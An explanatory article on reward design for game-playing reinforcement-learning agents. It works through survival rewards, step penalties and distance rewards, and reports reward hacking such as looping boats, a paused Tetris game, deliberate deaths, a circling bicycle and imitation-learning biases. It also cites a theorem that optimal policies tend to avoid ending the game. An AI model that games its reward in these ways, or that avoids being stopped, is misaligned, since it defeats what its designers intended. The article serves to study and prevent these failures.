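# Rewarding survival time or progress in game-playing agents

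## How a game agent is rewarded, and why designers use proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error using a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. Researchers have long tested the method on games because they are easy to run and most of them keep score. A designer who wants an agent to reach the end of a level often finds that rewarding only the finish teaches it nothing. The designer then rewards something easier to count, such as the number of actions the player survives or the distance it covers. The agent learns to survive or to cover distance, but whether it also reaches the end depends on the details of the reward and the level.

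### Learning from reward

At each moment in training, the game is in some state, which includes the player's position, surroundings and remaining health. The agent picks an action, such as stepping right or jumping. The game then moves to a new state, the reward function produces a number that may be positive, negative or zero, and the agent picks again. One play of the game is called an episode, and it ends when the agent succeeds, dies or reaches a cap on the number of actions.

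The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy is usually close to random when training starts. The agent plays many episodes, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

"More reward" here means more over the whole episode. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and training aims to make the return as large as possible, so an agent can learn to give up a small reward now for a bigger one later. Most methods also count later rewards for somewhat less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, once per step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 2, 0 and 10 on three successive actions, the discounted return is

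2 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 10) = 2 + 0 + 8.1 = 10.1

against a plain sum of 12. With γ close to 1 the distant future matters nearly as much as the present; with γ at 0 only the next reward matters. The choice can change what the agent learns. If a win pays 1 and nothing else pays anything, then without discounting a slow win earns exactly as much as a fast one, and training has no reason to favour speed.

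The designer's intended goal, here reaching the end of the level, appears nowhere in this loop except through the reward function.

### Two example levels

Two small invented levels illustrate what follows. The corridor level is a row of squares numbered 0 to 20. The player starts at square 0, and a flag at square 20 marks the end. Each action moves the player one square or leaves it in place. Square 8 has a pit, which the player can jump or fall into, and a fall ends the episode. Jumping is no slower than walking, so the fastest finish takes 20 actions. A player that walks straight ahead without jumping falls in after 8 actions. Otherwise, the episode stops after 200 actions, ten times as many as the fastest finish needs, so the player has plenty of time to do nothing.

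The fork level has no pit. Its upper route runs right from square 0 to a wall at square 16. The only way to reach the flag at square 20 is to drop into a lower corridor at square 3. The drop takes no extra action, so the shortest finish again takes 20 actions, and the cap is the same. A player that walks past the drop enters a dead end. From the wall, it must walk 13 squares back to the left, moving further from the flag with each step, before it can take the drop.

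### Why paying only for winning often fails

The obvious reward function for either level gives 1 for touching the flag and 0 for everything else. This matches the goal well, because the agent earns a reward only by finishing the level, but it is difficult to learn from.

Researchers call such a reward sparse. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of exploration methods, defines a sparse reward as one that arrives only after the agent has carried out a long sequence of specific actions, while a dense reward arrives after almost every action. A beginner doesn't know the sequence and can only try actions at random, which is much less likely to succeed as the sequence gets longer. In a game that requires 20 correct choices in a row, with three options each time and no room for error, a random player wins about once in 3.5 billion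 attempts. The odds are better in the corridor because the player can take back a wasted step, but a fall into the pit can't be undone, and real games are much longer than 20 actions.

An agent rewarded only for winning receives zero in every episode until its first win. A learning algorithm works by comparing outcomes, so it has nothing to learn from when they are all the same. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that simulated battles provide no learning signal if every play ends in a loss. *Action Guidance* (2020) notes that in real-time strategy games, where players build and command armies without taking turns, an agent with a sparse reward sometimes never reaches that reward during training.

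NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is an extreme case. To win, the player has to descend through a maze of monsters and traps, retrieve an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives an agent no usable signal.

Rewarding only the result sometimes works. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go to a superhuman standard that way, and *AI and Wargaming* counts its ability to cope with such sparse rewards as a triumph of the method. AlphaZero played against itself, so one side won every game that was not a draw, and there were wins to learn from at the start. An agent learning to cross a corridor with a pit in it, by contrast, has no equally weak opponent to beat. Even in games with opponents, designers sometimes use a short-term reward.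 OpenAI's team for the battle game Dota 2 designed one by hand from its knowledge of the game.

### Proxy rewards, reward hacking and meaningless actions

The common remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way so that the agent gets feedback before it ever wins. Ideally the added reward would measure true progress, the number of actions still needed to reach the flag. But to compute that number, the designer has to know the shortest path from every position, and a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent. As *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* observes, finding the shortest path is the same as solving the navigation problem.

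Designers use what the game already tracks: the number of actions taken and the player's horizontal position. Both usually correlate with success, because a player that reaches the flag has stayed alive and, in most levels of this kind, has moved to the right. A proxy reward is a reward for something that usually accompanies the intended goal but is not the goal itself. A survival reward gives the agent credit for every action after which the player is still alive. A distance reward gives it credit for moving in a chosen direction or towards a target.

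The proxy and the goal go together in the plays a sensible person would make, which are the ones the designer has in mind. Training covers a far wider range of plays, including ones no person would bother with, where that link may not hold, and it keeps whichever earn the most reward. *Action Guidance* describes how hard it is to choose the right amount of shaping. An agent given too little never finds the real reward, while one given too much learns to maximise the shaping instead.

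Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the name in their title for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm simply flipped the block over. Among games the best-known case is the boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. NetHack agents did something similar. Since winning was too rare, researchers trained them on game score, and in a 2021 competition many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. (Theorists also have a strict notion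 of an unhackable proxy, one on which no improvement can ever come at the expense of the true goal.)

Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that exploit the reward from hacks that exploit the environment, for example through a bug in the game, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Waiting and pacing are legal moves that need no bug, and they cause trouble only because they earn reward.

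A meaningless action is a harmless action that collects or protects reward without bringing the intended goal nearer. Examples include standing still in the corridor under a survival reward and stepping back and forth between two squares. The definition covers only harmless actions because an action that kills the player usually reduces its reward, so training tends to remove it. Whether an action is meaningless also depends on the situation. Standing still can be the right move when a moving obstacle blocks the way. In the fork level, walking left from the wall is the only way the player can still reach the flag, even though it may look like a retreat.

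### Wrong optimum or local optimum

Suppose that after long training, an agent in the corridor level walks to square 7 and stands at the edge of the pit until the cap ends the episode. This behavior could have two quite different causes, and we can't tell which from a recording.

In a wrong optimum, waiting at the pit earns a higher return than finishing, so the agent has learned well the wrong task that the designer set. In a local optimum, finishing earns more, but the agent never discovers this. It keeps waiting because every small change to its behaviour lowers the return, for instance when a badly timed jump ends in the pit.

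*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes the Optimization Verification test, which checks whether poor performance comes from the reward function or the learning algorithm. In Ng's example, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off. The reward function scores each flight, perhaps −1,000 for a crash and a positive number for a safe landing, depending on how smooth it was. After training, the program lands more roughly than a human pilot, so the designer scores one flight by each under the same reward function. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one, so the algorithm needs work. If the pilot's flight scores the same or lower, the reward function needs work.

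The human player only has to do clearly better than the agent, so this check is easy for a game level. Someone plays to the flag, and the designer compares that run's return with the agent's. If the human's run earns more, the reward function ranks those two runs correctly, but a behaviour that neither has tried may still earn more than both.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, in which the behaviour that earns the most reward is not what the designer wanted, rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses. A designer who tries to fix the problem with longer training or a stronger learner should therefore expect more of the unwanted behaviour. For the same reason, good results with a weak agent are only weak evidence that a reward function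 is well specified.

Humanoid is a simulated human figure that has to learn to walk. Its standard reward function includes 5 points for every time step on which the figure has not fallen. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes training it with a method that makes small random changes to a policy and moves the policy towards the changes that earned more. The figure learned to stand still for a thousand steps, which earns about 5,000 points. Walking can earn more, and the researchers set 6,000 as the mark for having learned it. But a figure that is only beginning to walk falls early and loses 5 points for every remaining step. Standing still was therefore a likely local optimum, because small changes to the policy reduced the reward.

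The researchers subtracted the survival reward during training but evaluated their policies with the standard reward function, and the policies then reached 6,000. Temporarily changing the reward can therefore help an agent escape a local optimum while the standard of success stays the same. That standard has to change if the optimum itself is wrong. A local optimum can also be fixed without changing the reward, through more exploration or a curriculum that starts with easier tasks. In the corridor, such a curriculum might start some episodes on the far side of the pit.

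When the same researchers trained with 100 random seeds, each producing a different stream of random numbers, some runs reached high returns and others settled into locally optimal behaviour. If two runs share a reward function and one ends with a much better return, the other has not found the optimum.

The distinction is easy to miss in practice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that, of survival rewards of 0, 1 and 5 tested on a simulated two-legged walker, 1 worked best. When the value was too small the walker fell forward, and when it was too large the walker stood still. The researchers call both outcomes local minima, their term for the same kind of trap. That is right about standing still if a steady walk is possible, because a walker that stays on its feet collects the same survival reward plus a reward for moving. If every step carried an unavoidable risk of a fall, a large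 enough survival reward would make standing still the true optimum, and no amount of exploration would get the walker to walk.

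## Counting actions: rewards for staying alive and penalties for taking time

The survival reward that kept the simulated walker on its feet is about the simplest reward a designer can write. The step penalty, which subtracts a point for every action to make the agent hurry, is just as simple. Both rewards depend on the number of actions and not on where the flag is, so an agent can learn about finishing from them only through the way an episode ends. The corridor is small enough that a few sums can show which behaviour scores highest under each reward.

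### A survival reward in the corridor

Suppose the agent's only reward is +1 for every action after which the player is still alive, without discounting. A player that walks into the pit dies on its eighth action and earns 7. A player that jumps the pit and goes straight to the flag earns 20, because touching the flag ends the episode. A player that stands still on square 0 until the cap earns 200, ten times as much as the one that reaches the flag, so standing still is an optimal strategy under this reward even though the player never reaches the flag.

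The natural fix is to add a bonus, B, for touching the flag. A player that finishes promptly then earns 20 + B, which is more than 200 if B is above 180. But a player that stands still for 180 actions before setting off touches the flag on the 200th action and earns 200 + B.

| Behaviour | No bonus | B = 100 | B = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into the pit | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Finish in 20 actions | 20 | 120 | 220 |
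| Wait until the cap | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wait, then finish on action 200 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

An agent that finishes on action t earns t + B, so each action of delay adds a point, however large the bonus B is. The bonus gives the agent a reason to reach the flag, but not to reach it sooner. A designer who only wants the level finished might accept that, but if the agent waits until the last moment, a single mistake near the end loses the whole bonus.

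Discounting changes the result. Let c be the survival reward per action, and remove the cap. An agent that touches the flag on action n collects c on each of n actions, each worth a little less than the one before, and the bonus on the last of them:

return = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹B

An agent that waits for ever collects c/(1 − γ). Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of finishing:

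advantage = γⁿ⁻¹ × [B − cγ/(1 − γ)]

If the bracket is positive, finishing as early as possible is best, because γⁿ⁻¹ shrinks as n grows. If the bracket is negative, every delay increases the return, so the optimal agent never finishes. Finishing promptly is therefore best only if B exceeds cγ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Waiting and then finishing is never best, because delaying by one action now reduces the discounted bonus by 1% as well as adding another survival reward.

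The threshold doesn't depend on the length of the level, but it rises steeply with γ, from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 999 at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises γ so that the agent can plan further ahead also has to raise the bonus, or an agent that used to finish may start to wait.

The figure of 99 also holds only if the player never misses the jump. An agent on square 7 can collect 100 points safely by waiting. If it clears the pit only half the time, the bonus has to reach about 212 before jumping scores more on average than waiting. A bonus large enough for a skilled agent can therefore be too small for a beginner, which then has good reason to stay on the near side of the pit and never becomes skilled.

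### When survival rewards help

None of this is a problem when staying alive is the goal. In an endless game, or in the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the number of steps survived is a fair measure of skill, so the designer can reward each step.

A survival reward can also be added to the game score. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used such a "live bonus" as a comparison for their own method, which learns an extra reward during training. They reasoned that an agent that lives longer has more chances to score. They tried four sizes of bonus on two Atari games, chose 0.01 per step, and added it to the score in 15 games. Their method beat an agent trained on score alone in all 15 games and beat the live-bonus agent in 13, losing in Space Invaders and Asterix. Its margin over the live-bonus agent was smaller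 than its margin over the score-only agent in every game except Double Dunk and Demon Attack, which suggests that the bonus helped somewhat in most games. In Demon Attack, the margin was 9% over the score-only agent and 38% over the live-bonus agent, so the bonus probably did harm there.

Zheng and colleagues also tested five simulated robots whose ordinary reward arrived only once every 20 steps. The live bonus helped two of them, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The researchers didn't test training on the live bonus alone, but they write that it "would completely fail" because the bonus doesn't encourage the robot to move forward.

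*Learning to Locomote* shows most clearly how much the size of the survival bonus matters. Its experiment used Walker2D, a flat walking figure in the PyBullet physics simulator, which fell forward with a bonus of 0, did best with 1 and stood still with 5. The reward function also rewards forward speed and penalizes effort, collisions and joints near their limits. The researchers trained the figure with TD3, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, and ran every setting with 10 random seeds. They tested all the policies without the survival bonus, so that no policy could score well just by collecting it. Policies trained with a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, still scored far higher than the others. Without any bonus in training, a basic gait was too difficult to discover.

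That 2020 experiment tested three values with one algorithm on one figure, so the number 1 has no significance outside it. The researchers also found that the risk depends on how the policy controls the figure's joints. When the policy chose target angles instead of forces, it could keep the figure standing with one fixed set of angles, and the survival bonus rewarded it for finding them. Walker2D got stuck in that posture more than the other figures. The researchers got it moving by using a wider range of starting poses early in training.

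Designers of locomotion controllers still use survival terms because real reward functions usually penalize effort. If the penalties outweigh the rewards early in training, each further step lowers the return, so the agent can get a higher return by falling early. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains controllers from recordings of human movement, grants a constant survival reward at each time step, partly to discourage early endings and partly to keep the total reward positive. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) relies mainly on milestones for forward progress, worth 2 points each, and adds only a very small constant per step to keep behaviour from degenerating immediately.

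A reward formula can also include a survival reward without labeling it as one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simulated muscle-driven body whose reward at each step is 1 minus a penalty for effort. The 1 acts as a survival reward. To test whether the agent could survive more often, the researchers trained a second agent for survival alone. The second agent's survival rate was 0.68, against 0.69 for the agent with the ordinary reward, and it used more muscle effort. The researchers treat this only as a check on one model under one training procedure, but it means a designer using a reward of this form may gain nothing from adding a separate survival reward.

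### The program that paused Tetris

The best-known case of a program pausing a game forever to avoid losing was not caused by a survival reward. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. Murphy published it at a joke conference, with a disclaimer that the work was real. In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces worse than at random and completed no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

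Murphy's program chose button presses by search instead of learning a policy from reward, and it had no survival reward. The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, where a game stores values such as the player's score, level and position. Murphy played each game briefly while the software recorded those bytes and then looked for combinations whose values tended to go up. It compared combinations in dictionary order, so a higher level number counted for more than any change of position within a level. To play, it tried sequences of button presses in an emulator, looking up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) ahead, and chose the next ten frames of input that seemed likely to produce the largest increases.

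Some of the bytes that went up had nothing to do with playing well. Frame counters and the cursor that controls the music advance even when the player does nothing, so waiting usually registered as a small improvement. During development, Murphy found that "press no buttons" sometimes displaced every other plan, and he had to limit its weight. In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it worked through bad plans, then unpaused when it found a good one and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that a paused game probably looked like modest progress because the music cursor was still moving. The same explanation fits the Tetris game, although he doesn't say so there.

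Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* describes the program as pursuing high scores, which is partly right. Dropping a piece in Tetris earns a few points, and Murphy thought that some of the learned combinations included the score, which would explain the hasty stacking. But the score doesn't rise during a pause, so pursuing points doesn't fully explain why the program stopped there.

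A true survival reward would have led to different behavior. With +1 per frame, pausing on the first frame is worth as much as pausing on the last, and every piece dropped before the pause only adds risk, so the agent would have no reason to play at all. In either case, if the game has a pause button, the designer should remove it from the agent's actions or stop the count while the game is paused.

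### A step penalty in the corridor

If the sign is reversed, so that every action subtracts 1 point and nothing else affects the score, waiting until the cap scores −200 and becomes the worst option instead of the best. Reaching the flag scores −20. The optimal agent walks straight into the pit, which scores −8 because the pit is nearer than the flag and the reward doesn't depend on how the episode ends.

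Finishing becomes the best choice once a bonus for reaching the flag, a penalty for dying, or the sum of the two exceeds 12. That number is the distance to the flag minus the distance to the pit, and it is the same from every square before the pit. In a larger level, the designer has to find the largest such difference and set the bonus, the penalty or their sum above it. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a bonus alone has to exceed 12.7, but a death penalty alone only has to exceed 11.2, because the death comes sooner and is discounted less.

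A very high death penalty, which a designer might set to be safe, can discourage the player from trying to jump the pit. With a penalty of 1,000, a fall scores −1,008, so a player that can't yet jump reliably does better to stand still and take the −200. The player has to clear the pit about 82% of the time before trying is worthwhile. A large finish bonus doesn't discourage trying, because without a death penalty even a certain fall scores −8, which is still better than −200. If only one of the two terms is to be large, it should be the bonus.

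The fork level has no pit, so a step penalty is enough on its own there. A direct finish scores −20. A player that walks past the drop to the wall and comes back uses 26 extra actions and scores −46, while a player that stays at the wall scores −200. So even at the end of the dead end, the reward function correctly ranks walking away from the flag as the best choice.

*What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), a simulation study, gives some support for prioritizing the completion bonus. It examines rewards for simulated human bodies that learn to operate interfaces, for instance by pressing buttons. All the models trained without a bonus for completing the task consistently failed to complete it, and adding a penalty for effort didn't improve performance.

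### Why a penalty can be easier to learn from than a prize

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement because a slow escape earns the same return as a fast one. Adding a penalty for each step gives faster escapes a higher return.

The penalty can also help the agent find the exit in the first place. In the corridor, an agent that never reaches the flag and never falls scores −200 in every episode, and a learning algorithm that compares only whole episodes learns as little from a constant −200 as from a constant 0. But many algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state. Suppose all those estimates start at 0. If only the flag gives a reward, an action that leads nowhere keeps its estimate of 0, so the agent can't distinguish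 it from an action it has never tried. If every action carries a penalty of 1, the estimate for a tried action drops below 0. Untried actions then have higher estimates, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate explores the level systematically.

In the 1990s, Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed that if an agent is rewarded only at the goal, the number of actions it takes before it first reaches the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every action carries a penalty, that number grows only polynomially. Their analysis covers only predictable worlds where the agent can always still reach the goal, so it doesn't apply to a level with a fatal pit.

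*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports tests of whether sending an agent back to the start at random moments speeds up learning. One task was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers used an extended version of the valley and subtracted 1 point per step. With this penalty, the learning curves for different restart rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates did slight harm. The researchers explain that the penalty gives the agent a signal at every step, so "exploration is no longer the bottleneck". MountainCar suits a step penalty particularly well because the car cannot die.

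### Dying on purpose

Agents sometimes learn to die even without a step penalty. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from the Coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues describe agents, rewarded with the game score, that kill themselves at a precise moment in level 1. Dying makes them repeat part of the level, where they earn more points than they would on level 2. Earlier researchers had also noticed this behavior.

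Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that is still bad at it earns more by replaying Level 1. By contrast, entering the pit in the corridor is the global optimum under a step penalty alone.

The researchers also trained a comparison agent with a penalty for dying on level 1 that was 15,000 points larger than the best return any agent had achieved. No later reward could make up for such a death, so dying on purpose was a mistake under this reward function. The death rate fell but did not appear to be approaching zero, and at random times the agent got stuck in a policy of dying quickly. In Pong, where they gave a similar penalty for entering a forbidden zone, the researchers traced the problem to forgetting. An agent that has avoided a mistake for a long time stops getting reminders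 of how bad it is. Going above the threshold of 12 in the corridor therefore makes the intended behavior optimal, but it doesn't guarantee that a given learner will always behave that way.

### Survival bias and termination bias in imitation learning

A designer who doesn't want to choose rewards by hand can have a program learn them from recordings of an expert. The sign of the reward still matters, but it is easier to overlook because nobody chose it deliberately.

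In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), one network plays and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish its play from an expert's. For each situation and action, the discriminator estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert, and the agent receives a higher reward when D is higher. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Because the agent receives no reward after an episode ends, the first formula gives it an incentive to prolong the episode, while the second gives it an incentive to end the episode early.

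Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A well-trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and close to 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns a total discounted reward of 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06. The detour earns more because each return to state 1 lets the imitator collect the reward for moving to state 2 again.

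Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this survival bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They call the opposite fault, a preference for ending the episode in any way available, termination bias. They consider an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent can then follow the expert until one step before the goal and alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This loop yields at least as much return as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ above about 0.618, and the values used in practice are nearly always higher.

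They tested this in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the episode also ends in failure if the agent opens the wrong door (GoToDoor), opens two doors in the wrong order (RedBlueDoors), or touches lava (DistShift). The table gives the share of successful test plays, with 20 plays for each of three random seeds.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
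|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned value for the end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The most informative rows are those for agents that received the same reward at every step, which gave them no information about the expert. When the reward was positive, they never succeeded in any environment. When it was negative, they solved Empty every time because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses, so their success there is not evidence of imitation. The same negative reward produced no successes in RedBlueDoors, where opening the blue door straight away ends the episode sooner. In GoToDoor, the agent headed for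 the nearest of four doors. The paper's text gives its success rate as 25%, as expected by chance, but the table gives 38%.

There are two proposals for removing the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state in which the agent remains forever, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. In the corridor with a survival reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent would in effect keep collecting 1 point per step after it touches the flag, so finishing and waiting would both be worth 100. The rewards after the end would add 99 to the value of the final action. This equals the finish bonus calculated earlier, which has to replace the survival rewards that the agent gives up by finishing.

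Jena and colleagues object that a single end state can't distinguish success from failure, and they blame this for the 26% in GoToDoor. They measured their own version of the method, adapted to a different kind of learning algorithm, so the figure may not hold for the original. Their alternative is the neutral reward in the last row, which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below. A wrong step then loses about as much reward as a right step gains, and a loop no longer produces a positive net reward.

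The neutral reward did best or joint best in all five worlds. Its lead over the learned negative reward is only 4 percentage points in GoToDoor, too little to mean much with 60 test plays, but is more convincing in DistShift. A larger concern is that an older method called AIRL already used essentially the same formula, and Kostrikov and colleagues found a problem with it. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early. They observed this problem in environments where staying alive matters. Jena and colleagues tested only worlds with a task to complete, so their results don't settle whether a neutral formula is enough when the goal is to survive.

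### What the agent should know about the cap

With an undiscounted survival reward and a finish bonus, the best behaviour was to touch the flag on exactly action 200. An agent can do that only if it has a count of its actions, and many agents receive only the game state as input.

An agent that can't see the count can still earn more by delaying. Suppose it walks to square 19 and then steps onto the flag with a probability of 2% per action. With a bonus of 200, it finishes in 97% of episodes and earns about 262 on average, compared with 220 for finishing promptly. In a recording, it would seem to move aimlessly next to the flag. If the time limit is part of the game, as a level timer is, the agent should see the remaining time, because the right action depends on it.

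Often, though, the cap exists only to give the agent a fresh start now and then during training. The usual mistake is then to treat the cap as the end of the game. Many algorithms move their estimate of an action's value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When the episode ends, they leave out the second term, which is correct after a fall into the pit because nothing follows. But suppose an agent waits at square 7 for a survival reward of 1 per action, with γ = 0.99, so that waiting is worth 100. The target for standing still is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 on action 50, but only 1 on action 200 if the cap counts as an ending. The agent can't tell the two moments apart, so its estimate ends up as a blend of contradictory targets.

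According to *Learning to Locomote*, Pardo and colleagues showed in 2018 that the learner should keep the estimate of future reward in its target when an episode ends only because time has run out. The paper tested this with TD3 and found significant improvements, especially for two simulated figures that often last until the 1,000-step limit. It adds that designers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented, so it could plausibly explain why two teams get different results from the same reward.

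This correction makes the agent's estimates accurate but doesn't change the reward function. An agent that ignores the cap assigns waiting its full value of 100 points, so the finish bonus still has to exceed 99.

### Do most rewards favour keeping the game going?

Survival rewards are designed to favour long games. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that reward functions commonly favour staying in the game, including those that have no term for survival.

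For example, suppose that dying now leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves nine other final situations within reach, and that the agent will remain forever in whichever one it ends up in, collecting that situation's reward at every step. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten situations at random, the highest will fall on one that requires staying alive nine times out of ten, and a far-sighted agent will then avoid dying now. One of the paper's examples is Pac-Man, where for most reward functions the optimal policy doesn't let the ghosts catch the player immediately. The same argument applies to winning. If touching the flag closes off every other outcome, most reward functions give an agent a reason to delay touching it.

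The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained agents may be far from optimal. It assumes a finite game that the agent observes fully and rewards that depend on the state. The result about final situations also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ very close to 1. The game must also offer more outcomes to a player who stays in than to one who leaves. Finally, "most" refers to a count over all the ways of distributing a set of rewards among the states, but designers don't distribute rewards at random.

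The step penalty shows how much that last condition matters. It gives −1 for every action in the corridor and 0 forever after the game ends, so the optimal agent ends the game as fast as it can by going into the pit.

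## Measuring progress by distance

A distance reward can guide the agent towards the flag from the first step, unlike a count of actions. Designers can measure distance in several ways. In the corridor, these all give the same score to a player that walks straight to the flag, but very different scores to one that paces up and down.

### Six measures of progress

The table gives the undiscounted return for two behaviours in the corridor. One player finishes in 20 actions, and the other steps back and forth between squares 0 and 1 until the 200-action cap.

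| What earns the reward | What the designer has to know | Finish | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net movement to the right (a step left costs a point) | Position, and that the goal lies to the right | 20 | 0 |
| Rightward steps only (a step left costs nothing) | The same | 20 | 100 |
| Speed, whatever the direction | Speed | 20 | 200 |
| Each new square, once | Position and the furthest square so far | 20 | 1 |
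| Reduction in straight-line distance to the goal | Position and the goal's coordinates | 20 | 0 |
| Reduction in the length of the remaining path | A map and the shortest route from every square | 20 | 0 |

Net movement is a popular measure because it requires little. Speed requires even less, but it is safe to reward only if it is measured in a particular direction. Speed to the right, counted as negative when the agent moves left, is equivalent to net movement.

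Rewarding each new square requires a record of the furthest square the player has reached. The agent should also see this record, because the same step from square 5 to square 6 earns a point the first time and nothing afterwards.

Straight-line distance works for a goal in any direction, provided the designer knows where it is. The length of the remaining path measures true progress, but designers rarely know it in advance. In racing games, they can approximate it by drawing the centre line of the track once and measuring progress along it. In the corridor, straight-line distance and path length both agree with net movement because the way to the flag is a straight line. The two distances differ when a wall stands between the agent and the flag.

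A designer also has to reward the change in distance, not the distance itself. Suppose that after every action the agent loses one point for each square left to the flag. An agent that finishes in 20 actions then loses 19 + 18 + … + 0 = 190 points. An agent that walks into the pit loses only 124, because the losses stop after eight actions. This reward is a step penalty that gets smaller near the flag, and it has the same fault of making death the best result.

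### Why pacing earns nothing under net movement

Write x₀ for the starting position, x₁ for the position after one action, and so on. The return from net movement over n actions is

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

In the total, every position except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the end position minus the start position is left. The player's route between them doesn't affect the total. In the corridor, the highest possible total is 20, which the player can get only by touching the flag.

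Rewarding net movement also handles the pit fairly well. An agent that waits at the edge ends with 7 points, and one that falls in ends with 8 if the game counts the fatal step. A failed jump therefore scores no worse than waiting, while a successful one makes 12 more points available. Even an agent that clears the pit only one time in a hundred does better on average by jumping than by waiting, which was not the case under a survival reward or a large death penalty.

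Like a reward given only for winning, an undiscounted reward for net movement gives the agent no incentive to hurry. A designer can encourage speed by adding a small penalty for each step or using a discount factor below 1, though discounting has side effects.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

If leftward steps carry no penalty, they no longer cancel rightward ones. An agent that paces back and forth for 200 actions takes 100 steps right and earns 100 points, five times as much as it would by going straight to the flag. The best play takes 110 steps right and 90 steps left and touches the flag on the last action, for 110 points. As with the survival reward, a finish bonus doesn't remove the incentive to delay.

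In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the other half. They added that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle, which made this behaviour easy to keep up.

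In a similar example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the agent may circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a survival reward, which needs a different fix. The researchers who ran the 1998 experiment attribute the circling to their one-sided distance reward.

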